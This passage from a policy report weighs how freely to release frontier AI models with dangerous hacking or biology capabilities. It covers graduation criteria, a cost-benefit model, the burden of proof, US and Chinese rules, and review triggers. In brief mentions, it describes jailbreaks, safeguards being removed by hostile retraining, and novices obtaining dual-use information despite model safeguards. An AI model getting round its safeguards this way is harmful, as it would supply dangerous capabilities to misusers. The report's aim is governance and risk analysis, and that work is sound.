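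Some of these benefits don't require full publication. For example, auditors can inspect weights under a confidentiality agreement. Being able to download the weights also isn't enough to make users independent. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that an openly licensed system can remain out of reach for most people because the data, computing and expertise are concentrated elsewhere. If a hospital can't run Kimi K3 itself, publication may only give it a wider choice of hosting companies.

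A developer can often provide much of the privacy, competition and independence that open weights offer by publishing a weaker model and hosting the strongest one, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The dispute is then about how much users lose by running a model that is some months behind. The loss is probably small for translation or office work, but it could be large for a defender facing an attacker who has the newest tools. Hosted access helps that defender only if the provider grants it.

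## Weigh the evidence and choose a level of access

The evidence a release committee reviews will rarely all support the same decision. Open-weight models may have nearly caught up while most known flaws remain unpatched, or a model's safeguards may be strong while nobody knows how much the model would help a terrorist. The committee therefore needs to decide beforehand what evidence is enough for each level of access.

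### Six graduation criteria

Graduation criteria are the conditions that a developer or government must show are met before a capability moves to a freer level of access. The list below is based on the export control record and the current evidence on AI. No law or company policy contains this list, and people who weigh the evidence differently could reasonably change it.

| Criterion | Evidence that passes | Evidence that fails | Past error it guards against |
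|---|---|---|---|
| The specification of the capability is precise | A task, user, cost and success rate that outsiders can test on any model | A model's name, its size or one benchmark score | Rating computers in MTOPS, which missed clusters |
| The restriction no longer delays dangerous actors enough to justify its cost | Substitutes that each dangerous group can already use, or losses to defenders that outweigh the remaining delay | A forecast that rivals will catch up, or a substitute that only states can use | Late: the 40-bit encryption limit. Early: the computer threshold of 2002 |
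| Defences are in place | Fixes running on most exposed machines, including those of hospitals and schools | Counts of flaws found or patches written | Supplying the CIRUS reactor before inspections existed |
| Safeguards hold at the proposed level | Outsiders' repeated attacks cost more than likely misusers can pay, and defenders get their work done | A block rate for one known jailbreak, or, for published weights, any test without hostile retraining | Letting sellers judge their own customers, as in the Chelyabinsk-70 sale |
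| The worst remaining loss is tolerable, given what the provider can recall | An estimate of the worst plausible loss before anyone could react, below a limit set in advance | An estimate of average harm only | Building the Kama River truck factory |
| Review triggers are set | Named events that reopen the decision, and a person who must then act | A promise to monitor the situation | The satellite rules of 1999, which took fifteen years to correct |

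The committee should go through the list once for each level of access and choose the freest level at which the capability passes.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a strict rule for combining different kinds of evidence. It sorts AI systems into three tiers, for learning, research and frontier work, and assesses each system's capability, autonomy, field of use and demonstrated safety. The most worrying assessment determines the tier. Until a developer has shown that its system is safe, users get the narrowest access the tier allows, or the system moves provisionally to a more restricted tier.

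This rule prevents a developer from offsetting a dangerous capability with good paperwork. But none of the four assessments covers substitutes, so the rule could keep a model restricted after everybody can download an equivalent. A more flexible rule would require a precise specification, a tolerable worst loss and review triggers, and let strength on some of the other criteria make up for weakness on others. For example, slow patching is a poor reason to keep a restriction that no longer delays anyone dangerous. A hosted release can also go ahead before defenders have finished patching if safeguards stop nearly all misusers.

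### Commey's comparison of four policies

Commey puts many of the same considerations into one calculation. For each of four policies, it adds up the benefits over time, then subtracts the harm and a one-time loss for anything that can't be taken back. Commey discounts later years, so harm a year from now counts about 70 percent as much as harm today. Harm rises more than proportionally as attackers' lead over defenders grows.

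Commey first scores the policies using a baseline set of invented values, under which sophisticated adversaries wait about 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders about 1.43. Commey then repeats the calculation for 2,048 settings that vary thirteen inputs at once, including the speed of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of settings in which it scores best |
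|---|---|---|
| Controlled access (hosted or gated use only) | -1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, followed by safeguarded open weights | -1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights immediately | -1.112 | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights immediately | -1.955 | 6.8% |

Only the differences between the scores matter. The defender-first window scores best at the baseline, but only slightly better than immediate safeguarded release. Its best length is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation.

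The shares count settings spread evenly across ranges that Commey chose. They aren't probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each setting is. Controlled access came out best in 7.7 percent of settings when Commey narrowed the ranges and 32.3 percent when Commey widened them, although the facts about the world were the same in both calculations. With the widest ranges, controlled access nearly matched safeguarded open weights, which came out best in 33.4 percent of settings.

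The baseline ranking also depends heavily on an assumption about benefits. Commey gives safeguarded open weights a yearly benefit of 0.34 and controlled access 0.08, to reflect gains such as privacy, competition and local control. Over time that difference is worth about 0.74 points, about twice the 0.35 by which safeguarded weights beat controlled access. If the two benefits were equal, controlled access would rank higher. Commey varies the size of the benefits across the 2,048 settings but keeps their order the same.

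A committee can learn more from which factors change the ranking. Controlled access ranks first in 2.5 percent of settings in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. As the benefits of openness increase, the share of settings where it ranks first falls from 31.5 to 6.5 percent. Adversaries' speed in finding substitutes matters less. Controlled access ranks first in 25.3 percent of settings where they are slowest and 12.9 percent where they are fastest. Testers measure the open-weight lag every few months, but hardly anyone measures how much harm new misusers would do or how much good excluded users would do. These two estimates probably deserve more of a committee's time.

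Commey also considers a state adversary that already has an adequate substitute. Safeguarded open weights then beat controlled access if

*b* + *d* − *m* > *ρI*.

Here *b* is the extra yearly benefit from openness, *d* is the harm that defenders would prevent each year with the model, *m* is the added misuse, *I* is the one-time irreversible loss and *ρ* is the discount rate. With the baseline values, *b* is 0.26, *m* is 0.21 and *ρI* is 0.13, so publication is better if *d* exceeds 0.08. If openness had no extra benefit, *d* would have to exceed 0.34. Even in the case most favourable to release, the decision depends on how much harm defenders would actually prevent with the weights.

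The comparison treats hosted and gated access as a single policy, so it cannot help developers with the choice they now face most often, which is whether to limit a model to vetted users or host it publicly with safeguards.

### A decision about software flaws

Suppose a developer wants to widen access to a model that is about as good as GPT-6.2 Astra at finding unknown flaws in maintained software and building working exploits. In December 2026 the restriction still delays people from getting these capabilities elsewhere, because nobody has reported an open-weight model solving the hardest cyber range at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). If open-weight models still lag by the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which dates from September, would arrive between January and April 2027.

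Measuring a model's lag in months can hide a large difference in the most dangerous skill. In July, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, while the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The late November tally showed patches for only about 12 percent of the open-source flaws, so defences are not yet in place. The model's accuracy was not the main problem. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious and found that 91 percent were real flaws, though only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

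The same update contains a good argument for wider hosted access. Companies scanning their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that any business could buy, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies being able to fix their own code without waiting for volunteers. Many organisations that could do the same are outside the vetted programmes for the strongest models.

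To compare levels of access, assume the following for one year, in arbitrary units of harm:

- Excluded defenders would prevent 100 units if they had the full capability.
- Opportunistic misusers would do 300 units of harm without safeguards.
- Sophisticated adversaries would do 20 extra units of harm, with or without safeguards.
- Hosted safeguards stop 90 percent of the opportunistic misuse and 10 percent of the defenders' work.

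Public hosted access then prevents 90 units of harm and causes 50, a net gain of 40. If misusers can easily remove the refusals, publishing the weights prevents 100 units and causes 320, a net loss of 220. On these assumptions, the developer should open the hosted model to the public and keep the weights private.

The decision on hosted access would change if the safeguards stopped less than about 77 percent of opportunistic misuse or blocked more than half of the defenders' work. The developer can measure both rates before release. The Hugging Face refusals suggest that the safeguards might block too much of some kinds of defensive work. In that case, vetted access can help the defenders whom the public model refuses. The developer should also limit exploit-building to vetted users at first, since most organisations can fix their own code without a finished exploit.

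Publication would become worthwhile only if unrestricted misuse fell below 80 units while the benefit to defenders stayed at 100. Patching reduces misuse, but it also leaves defenders with less to find. If a rival published an equivalent model that anyone could run, both figures would fall towards zero. The decision would then matter much less for security, and the other benefits of openness could settle it.

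### A decision about a novice seeking a pathogen

The second capability is step-by-step help that would let somebody without laboratory training obtain a dangerous pathogen. Here even the model's effect is uncertain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on work with viruses. Half could use the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, while the other half could use only the internet.

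Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is consistent with AI being a slight hindrance and with AI more than doubling the chance of success.

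Novices gained far more on computer-based problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that access to AI models made them 4.16 times as accurate. Novices with access beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, and 89.6 percent reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Answering questions is easier than laboratory work, so the two studies do not conflict.

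Both studies used models from 2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and traced part of its weak result to mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that new trials could find a larger effect. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience for protection. These are good reasons to repeat the trial, but neither article measures how much a current model helps a novice in a laboratory.

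Suppose that novices using the tools they already have run a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an outbreak that kills ten million people. The expected toll is then 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that wider access would save 100 lives a year through research by people who cannot get vetted access. These numbers are invented, like those for software. The table shows the extra expected deaths per year if the new model multiplies novices' chance of success.

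| Effect on novices' chance of success | Hosted, safeguards fail against 5% of attackers | Hosted, safeguards fail against 90% | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 20 | 360 | 400 |
| 2.6 times | 80 | 1,440 | 1,600 |
| 5.4 times | 220 | 3,960 | 4,400 |

Publishing the weights causes more deaths than it prevents in every row. It would break even only if the model raised novices' chance of success by no more than a tenth. Public hosted access with strong safeguards breaks even if the model triples that chance. A factor of three is just above the top of the trial's interval, which might seem to support release.

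That margin is too uncertain to rely on. The trial's factor applies to a single typical task. If an attack required five such tasks and AI independently made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall factor would be 5.4. If the initial chance of an outbreak were 1 in 1,000, hosted access would break even at a factor of only 1.2. But the trial compared AI with the internet alone, while a committee should compare a new model with the open-weight models that novices can already download, which would make the factor smaller. Because the errors could be this large in both directions, the capability should stay with vetted scientists.

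The number most likely to change the decision is a current model's effect on novices, compared with that of the best open-weight model. A larger trial would support a hosted release if the upper end of its uncertainty interval were well below the break-even factor and the safeguards also held. Better screening of DNA orders would also support a hosted release if it made success much less likely with or without AI.

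A trial of novices using chatbots would still leave out experts and people using AI agents. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some biological design work themselves and let experts test far more designs. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The case suggests that working as a scientist should not be enough to qualify someone for vetted access.

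### Why the two answers differ

People who defend software often need the dangerous capability itself, because finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. But most people who would benefit from AI in biology do not need step-by-step help for novices. A vaccine researcher already has a laboratory and can apply for vetted access, so withholding such help from the public does much less harm than withholding the software capability, as long as the classifiers don't block ordinary biology.

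A mistaken release is also probably easier to correct for hacking than for biology. A hacking model that is too freely available will probably cause many attacks of moderate size, and the provider can tighten its safeguards after the first few. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the first visible sign of the mistake could be an outbreak. Withdrawing the model would not stop the disease, so a biology release is less reversible than it looks, even if the provider hosts the model and can cut off access.

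### Who has to prove their case

When evidence is missing, the burden of proof determines whether a capability stays restricted, because those who want to release it must prove their case, or becomes public, because those who want to restrict it must prove theirs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) points out that AI policymakers will often have to weigh benefits and risks without a large body of scientific evidence.

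Other dangerous industries usually require the operator to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI developers should likewise have to demonstrate that their models are safe.

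*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds a legal argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent when New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its case over French nuclear tests. He reasoned that a party threatening irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it, and should therefore have to show that the damage will not occur. A dissent is a weak legal precedent, but his reasoning fits AI developers well, since they know far more than outsiders about their models and safeguards.

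The same reasoning can also place a burden of proof on those who restrict. In the encryption dispute, for example, only the NSA held the evidence that the limits were useful. A developer that restricts its own model may profit from the scarcity, as Commey notes. It seems fairest to ask each party to prove what it is best placed to know. The developer should show how its safeguards perform and what hostile retraining can do. A government that wants to keep a restriction should show, to cleared reviewers if necessary, that the adversaries it fears still lack a substitute.

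The main objection to placing the burden on developers is that they may be unable to meet it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites an estimate that AI companies have less than a 20 percent chance of producing safety cases that give high assurance, and would be unlikely to pause if they failed. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the simplest safety case, that a model is too weak to do serious harm, will probably no longer work for the most capable systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast, and how developers could apply more consistent standards for acceptable risk.

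One answer is to make the required confidence depend on the stakes. Let *L* be the net loss from a mistaken release and *D* the loss from a mistaken delay. Release is the better choice if the probability that it is safe exceeds

*L*/(*L* + *D*).

If mistakenly releasing a capability is as bad as mistakenly restricting it, the committee needs to be only slightly more than 50 percent confident that release is safe. If a mistaken release is nine times as bad, the committee needs to be 90 percent confident. If it is 9,999 times as bad, as it could be for a pathogen, the committee needs to be 99.99 percent confident.

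Testing alone cannot provide that kind of confidence. To be 95 percent sure that safeguards fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 independent attempts, testers would need about 30,000 attempts with no safeguard failures, and an attacker might still try something they hadn't thought of. For catastrophic capabilities, developers therefore need protection that does not depend on the model, such as DNA screening, and evidence that it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the model's safeguards.

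A very unlikely but enormous loss can also be used to justify any restriction forever, because almost any powerful model could conceivably lead to disaster, and a large enough imagined loss will outweigh every ordinary benefit. Anyone who defends a restriction on these grounds should have to describe a plausible route from the release to the disaster and show that the restriction blocks it. They should also count the disasters that the capability might prevent. A model that could help an attacker make a pathogen might also help a laboratory find a treatment months earlier, though vetted access can preserve much of that benefit.

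For most hacking capabilities in a hosted model, the burden of proof could reasonably start with the developer and then, after a fixed period of perhaps six months, pass to whoever wants to keep the restriction. By then open-weight models will often have caught up, and defenders will have had time to use a head start. Those who want to publish the weights of a model well ahead of every open one, or to give the public any access to help with pathogens, should keep the burden, because they could not undo the worst result of being wrong.

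## Settle who decides and what reopens the decision

A burden of proof is useful only if somebody has the authority to judge the evidence and a duty to revisit it. In the summer of 2026, it was often unclear who that was. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing itself. A Commerce Department order then led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, and OpenAI gave its next model only to customers known to the government.

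### Four possible deciders

| Decider | What it knows best | What may bias it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its model, safeguards and customers | Sales, rivalry and fear of scandal | Early if a rival is about to launch, late if scarcity pays |
| A government licensing office | What adversaries can already do | Blame for visible harm, lobbying, political favour | Usually late |
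| An independent evaluator | How different models perform on the same tests | Fees and future access from developers | Early, where its tests miss a danger |
| An international body | What its members choose to share | Rivalry between members | Keeping whatever rule it began with |

The developer has the best technical information but bears only part of the harm from a bad decision. Commey writes a developer's aim as maximising

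*π* − *χJ*,

where *π* is its profit under a given release policy, *J* is the total harm and *χ* is the share of that harm the developer bears itself, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. The same small share can produce both kinds of error. In this invented example, in millions of dollars, the developer bears 10 percent of the harm:

| Decision | Change in profit | Change in harm | Result for the developer | Result for society |
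|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch publicly to win users from a rival | +50 | +200 | +30 | −150 |
| Open up a profitable exclusive programme | −30 | −200 | −10 | +170 |

The developer makes an early error by launching and a late error by keeping the programme exclusive. It would avoid the early error if it bore more than 25 percent of the resulting harm, and the late error if it bore more than 15 percent. Courts can raise its share by making developers pay for damage. But it is much easier to sue over an attack that used a model than over one that an excluded engineer might have prevented, so liability would probably correct early errors better than late ones.

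Both leading American developers wanted to move faster than the government in 2026. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. According to *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on government control of AI, officials stopped Anthropic from expanding Glasswing. The companies may have been right, but both had a commercial interest in wider access.

A licensing office can use secret intelligence about adversaries, which a company can't. Its officials will usually lift restrictions too late, because people blame them mainly for visible harm. They may be able to delay a release without forbidding anything. Leicht expects agencies that see a model first to run their tests slowly and "call back on Monday instead of Friday". Lobbying can also lead officials to lift restrictions too early, as it probably did with the computer threshold of 2002.

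An office also needs people who understand the models. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained in June that the government had hired no such experts and was running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. His criticism seems somewhat too harsh, since the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

Independent evaluators can compare models from several companies, and Leicht hopes they will grow faster than the government's capacity. It would then be hard to argue that only intelligence agencies are competent to oversee AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, provides for such evaluators. But they can't see intelligence about adversaries, and they have a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them. A common fund could pay them instead, and somebody other than the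 developer could assign them to models.

Of the four, only an international body could address publication in other countries, but it would also be the slowest. The Wassenaar Arrangement could in principle list model weights, but Russia could block the listing, and China isn't a member. A body that needs consensus would lift existing restrictions too late and allow release too early where no restriction was in place.

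A sensible division of work would let the developer propose a level of access, an evaluator test the developer's claims, and the government object in writing within a fixed period. If the government doesn't object in time, the developer should be free to release a hosted model. Publishing the weights of a model much more capable than any existing open model should require the government's explicit agreement, which in the United States would probably require a new law.

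### The American weights rule of January 2025

The United States first tried to control model weights a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a rule that would have required a licence to export a closed model's weights to many countries if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could have deployed their models abroad without a licence, except in countries under an arms embargo.

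The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. This was in effect an automatic foreign availability test. Once somebody released a more powerful open model, the control on weaker closed models would end without a petition or an assessment.

The idea was good, but "less powerful" is hard to apply when an open model such as GLM-5.3 beats a closed model on one test and trails it on another. A developer could also have escaped the control by publishing its model's weights, which is irreversible. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody learned how the exemption would have worked.

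### The order of June 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on voluntary cooperation. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to select those partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

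In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. No provision covers how or when a model should move from those partners to the public. The test for covered models also considers only hacking, so a model could greatly help someone make a pathogen without being a covered model.

The order expressly creates no mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic's models, which had much the same effect as a mandatory licence.

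OpenAI's next release showed how the move to the public could work. On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 approved customers and that OpenAI did not name them.

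OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses. Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

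OpenAI had a commercial reason to object, and twelve days is a short delay for a model with such abilities. The customer list is harder to defend because no published rule determined who could be on it, and a hospital that was left out had nowhere to apply. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Trahan's complaint that there was "No law. No process. No oversight."

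The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the June controls no developer could treat a government request as voluntary. The centre, a left-leaning think tank, also warns that an administration could show favouritism by secretly giving its own party early access to a model before an election, or by holding back a company while clearing its rival. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if one did. The centre accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to write that power into law, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

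### What has become of the framework

The administration had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and discussed the text with technology companies the next day. It has not published the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, so the largest companies know rules that their smaller competitors have to guess.

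The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and in September received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

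Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the test tasks could train their models to do well or badly on them. But publishing the time limits, the criteria for trusted partners and the way to challenge a decision would not help anyone attack a water company. The NSA's role makes outside checks more important. According to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency has a key part in the testing programme. It also collects foreign intelligence, so it may benefit from software flaws that wider access would help defenders fix.

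*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said that it exempts open-weight models. If so, two administrations with very different views on AI have left the least reversible kind of release alone. One practical reason is that open models have been weaker, and another is that the US government can't make a Chinese developer submit to review. But an American developer whose model is more capable than every open one could avoid the review by publishing the model's weights.

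### China's draft controls

Several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so Chinese rules affect how long an American restriction can work. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's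 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption for public technology is sensible, because a licence requirement could not recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The effect on future models depends on how officials apply the simplified licensing. If it is a formality, Chinese developers will publish as before, but if officials use it to hold back the strongest hacking models, attackers everywhere may wait longer for a substitute.

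A calculation with Commey's waiting times shows how much this could matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten developers could each publish an equivalent of a restricted model, that each would take five years on average, and that seven of them are Chinese.

| Who holds back | Average wait for the first publication |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months |
| One American developer | 6.7 months |
| All three developers outside China | 8.6 months |
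| All seven Chinese developers | 20 months |

One country's restriction therefore achieves little if most potential publishers are elsewhere, though even a six-month delay can be useful if defenders patch quickly. The calculation assumes that developers decide independently whether to publish. If some publish only because a rival has, one developer's restraint will also delay others, and coordination would be more valuable than the table indicates.

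The consultancy RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits could put Chinese rivals ahead in developing and selling competing models. This is a good argument against limiting capabilities that Chinese models already have, but a weaker one for capabilities they lack, because foreign customers can't yet buy those from China either.

### A written release memorandum

Whoever decides should write a memorandum before restricting a capability or widening access to it. A few pages would be enough, with a confidential annex for anything that would help attackers. It should contain:

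- the capability, the users and the level of access, specified precisely enough for an outsider to test
- the evidence on each graduation criterion, including the best evidence against the decision
- forecasts with dates and probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that an equivalent open-weight model appears by April
- the expiry date, the review triggers and a plan for reversing the decision
- the name of the person responsible, and what that person's organisation gains from the decision

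The forecasts let others check the decision-maker's judgement later. If an office gives events a 70 percent chance and only 40 percent of them happen, it should stop basing decisions on its forecasts. Auditors could find the errors in the 2002 computer threshold because the president had been required to write down his reasons. Lutnick's June 2026 letter gave no such reasons for the controls on Anthropic's models.

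An outside auditor should then repeat the most important tests and add some of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith", and the objection also applies to claims about safeguards and to classified claims about adversaries. The auditor therefore needs staff with security clearances, and should publish its conclusion even when it must withhold the evidence.

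### Appeals by excluded defenders

The Commerce Secretary has four months to decide a company's foreign availability claim, which would be far too long for a defender during a break-in. Appeals against AI restrictions need an emergency route that gives an answer within hours and an ordinary route that takes perhaps ten working days.

Applicants should have to show who they are, which systems they defend and which task the public model refused. The person hearing the appeal should not work for the provider's sales team or for a competitor of the applicant. An approval can be narrow, such as one week's access to analyse records from the applicant's own network, to limit the damage from a mistake. A rejected appeal should come with reasons so the applicant can supply what was missing.

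### Events that reopen a decision

Review triggers need thresholds and a named person who must respond. These thresholds are only examples:

| Review trigger | Example of a threshold | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| New foreign weights | A tester shows that a downloadable model meets the specification | Whether the restriction still delays anyone dangerous |
| Falling run costs | A successful attack using open weights costs under $1,000 | Whether opportunistic misusers now have a substitute |
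| Safeguard failure | A jailbreak unlocks something no open model can do | Whether to narrow access immediately |
| Missed defence promise | Fewer than 80 percent of exposed machines have the fix by the agreed date | Whether more time would help, or more money for patching |
| Successful appeals | More than a third of excluded defenders win | Whether the entry rules are too strict |

Run costs are the easiest trigger to miss, because nobody announces when they cross a threshold. If a successful attack costs $8,000 and the cost halves every six months, it will reach $1,000 after 18 months. Somebody has to measure the cost every few months and report it.

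A provider should normally loosen access only after the review, but it can tighten hosted access beforehand because it can undo that decision the following week. For the same reason, an emergency restriction should lapse after perhaps two weeks unless its supporters produce a memorandum.

### What reversal can mean

| Level of access | What the provider can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Stop the work, delete spare copies, tighten security | Damage the model has already done outside |
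| Vetted users | Remove a customer or a tool, restore the classifiers | Exploits and reports that users saved |
| Public hosted use with safeguards | Block more requests, return one ability to vetted users, or switch the model off | Saved answers and models that rivals trained on them |
| Published weights | Ask websites and hosting companies to drop the model, warn defenders | Every downloaded copy |

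A provider should choose the narrowest reversal that removes the danger, and practise it in advance. Switching off whole models, as Anthropic did in June 2026, should be a last resort. If the concern is exploit-building, restricting that ability to vetted users again would avoid disrupting everyone else's work.

Reversing a release of published weights mostly means reducing the harm from copies that remain in use. For very large models, it can still limit access somewhat. Most people who want to use Kimi K3, for example, will probably have to rent it from a hosting company, so an agreement with the main hosts could cut off many opportunistic misusers. It would not stop a state or anyone else with enough processors to run the model.

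### Expiry dates and the case against them

Review triggers cover only the events someone anticipated, so every restriction should also have an expiry date. Six months might suit a hacking capability offered through hosted access, and a year might suit one in biology. Supporters of a restriction would need to write a new memorandum with current evidence to renew it. A second renewal should need approval from someone who did not make the original decision, since people are often reluctant to admit that their own restriction has stopped working.

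Opponents of automatic expiry can point out that reviewers may run out of time. Foreign availability assessments in the 1980s typically took far longer than their 90-day standard. If the controls had lapsed after 90 days, many items would have become free to export before anyone had assessed them. A developer that wants release could also exploit the deadline, since it holds most of the evidence about its model and could supply it slowly. And renewal can become routine, as it did when Congress repeatedly extended the Export Control Act of 1949.

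Some of these problems have practical remedies. Rules can pause the deadline while a developer withholds evidence, and a limit on renewals makes routine extension harder. Understaffing is more difficult to fix, because setting a deadline doesn't provide more experts.

Whether a restriction should end automatically when officials miss the deadline to renew it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a mistaken release does three times as much harm as a mistaken delay, automatic release makes sense only if more than 75 percent of the restrictions that nobody renews in time are safe to lift. That may well be true of hacking capabilities in a hosted model with good safeguards, especially since the provider can tighten access again. The required share would be much higher for help with pathogens and for the weights of a model far more capable than any open one. In those cases the restriction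 should stay in place after the deadline, but an outside panel should take over the decision, and the officials who missed the deadline should have to explain why in public.
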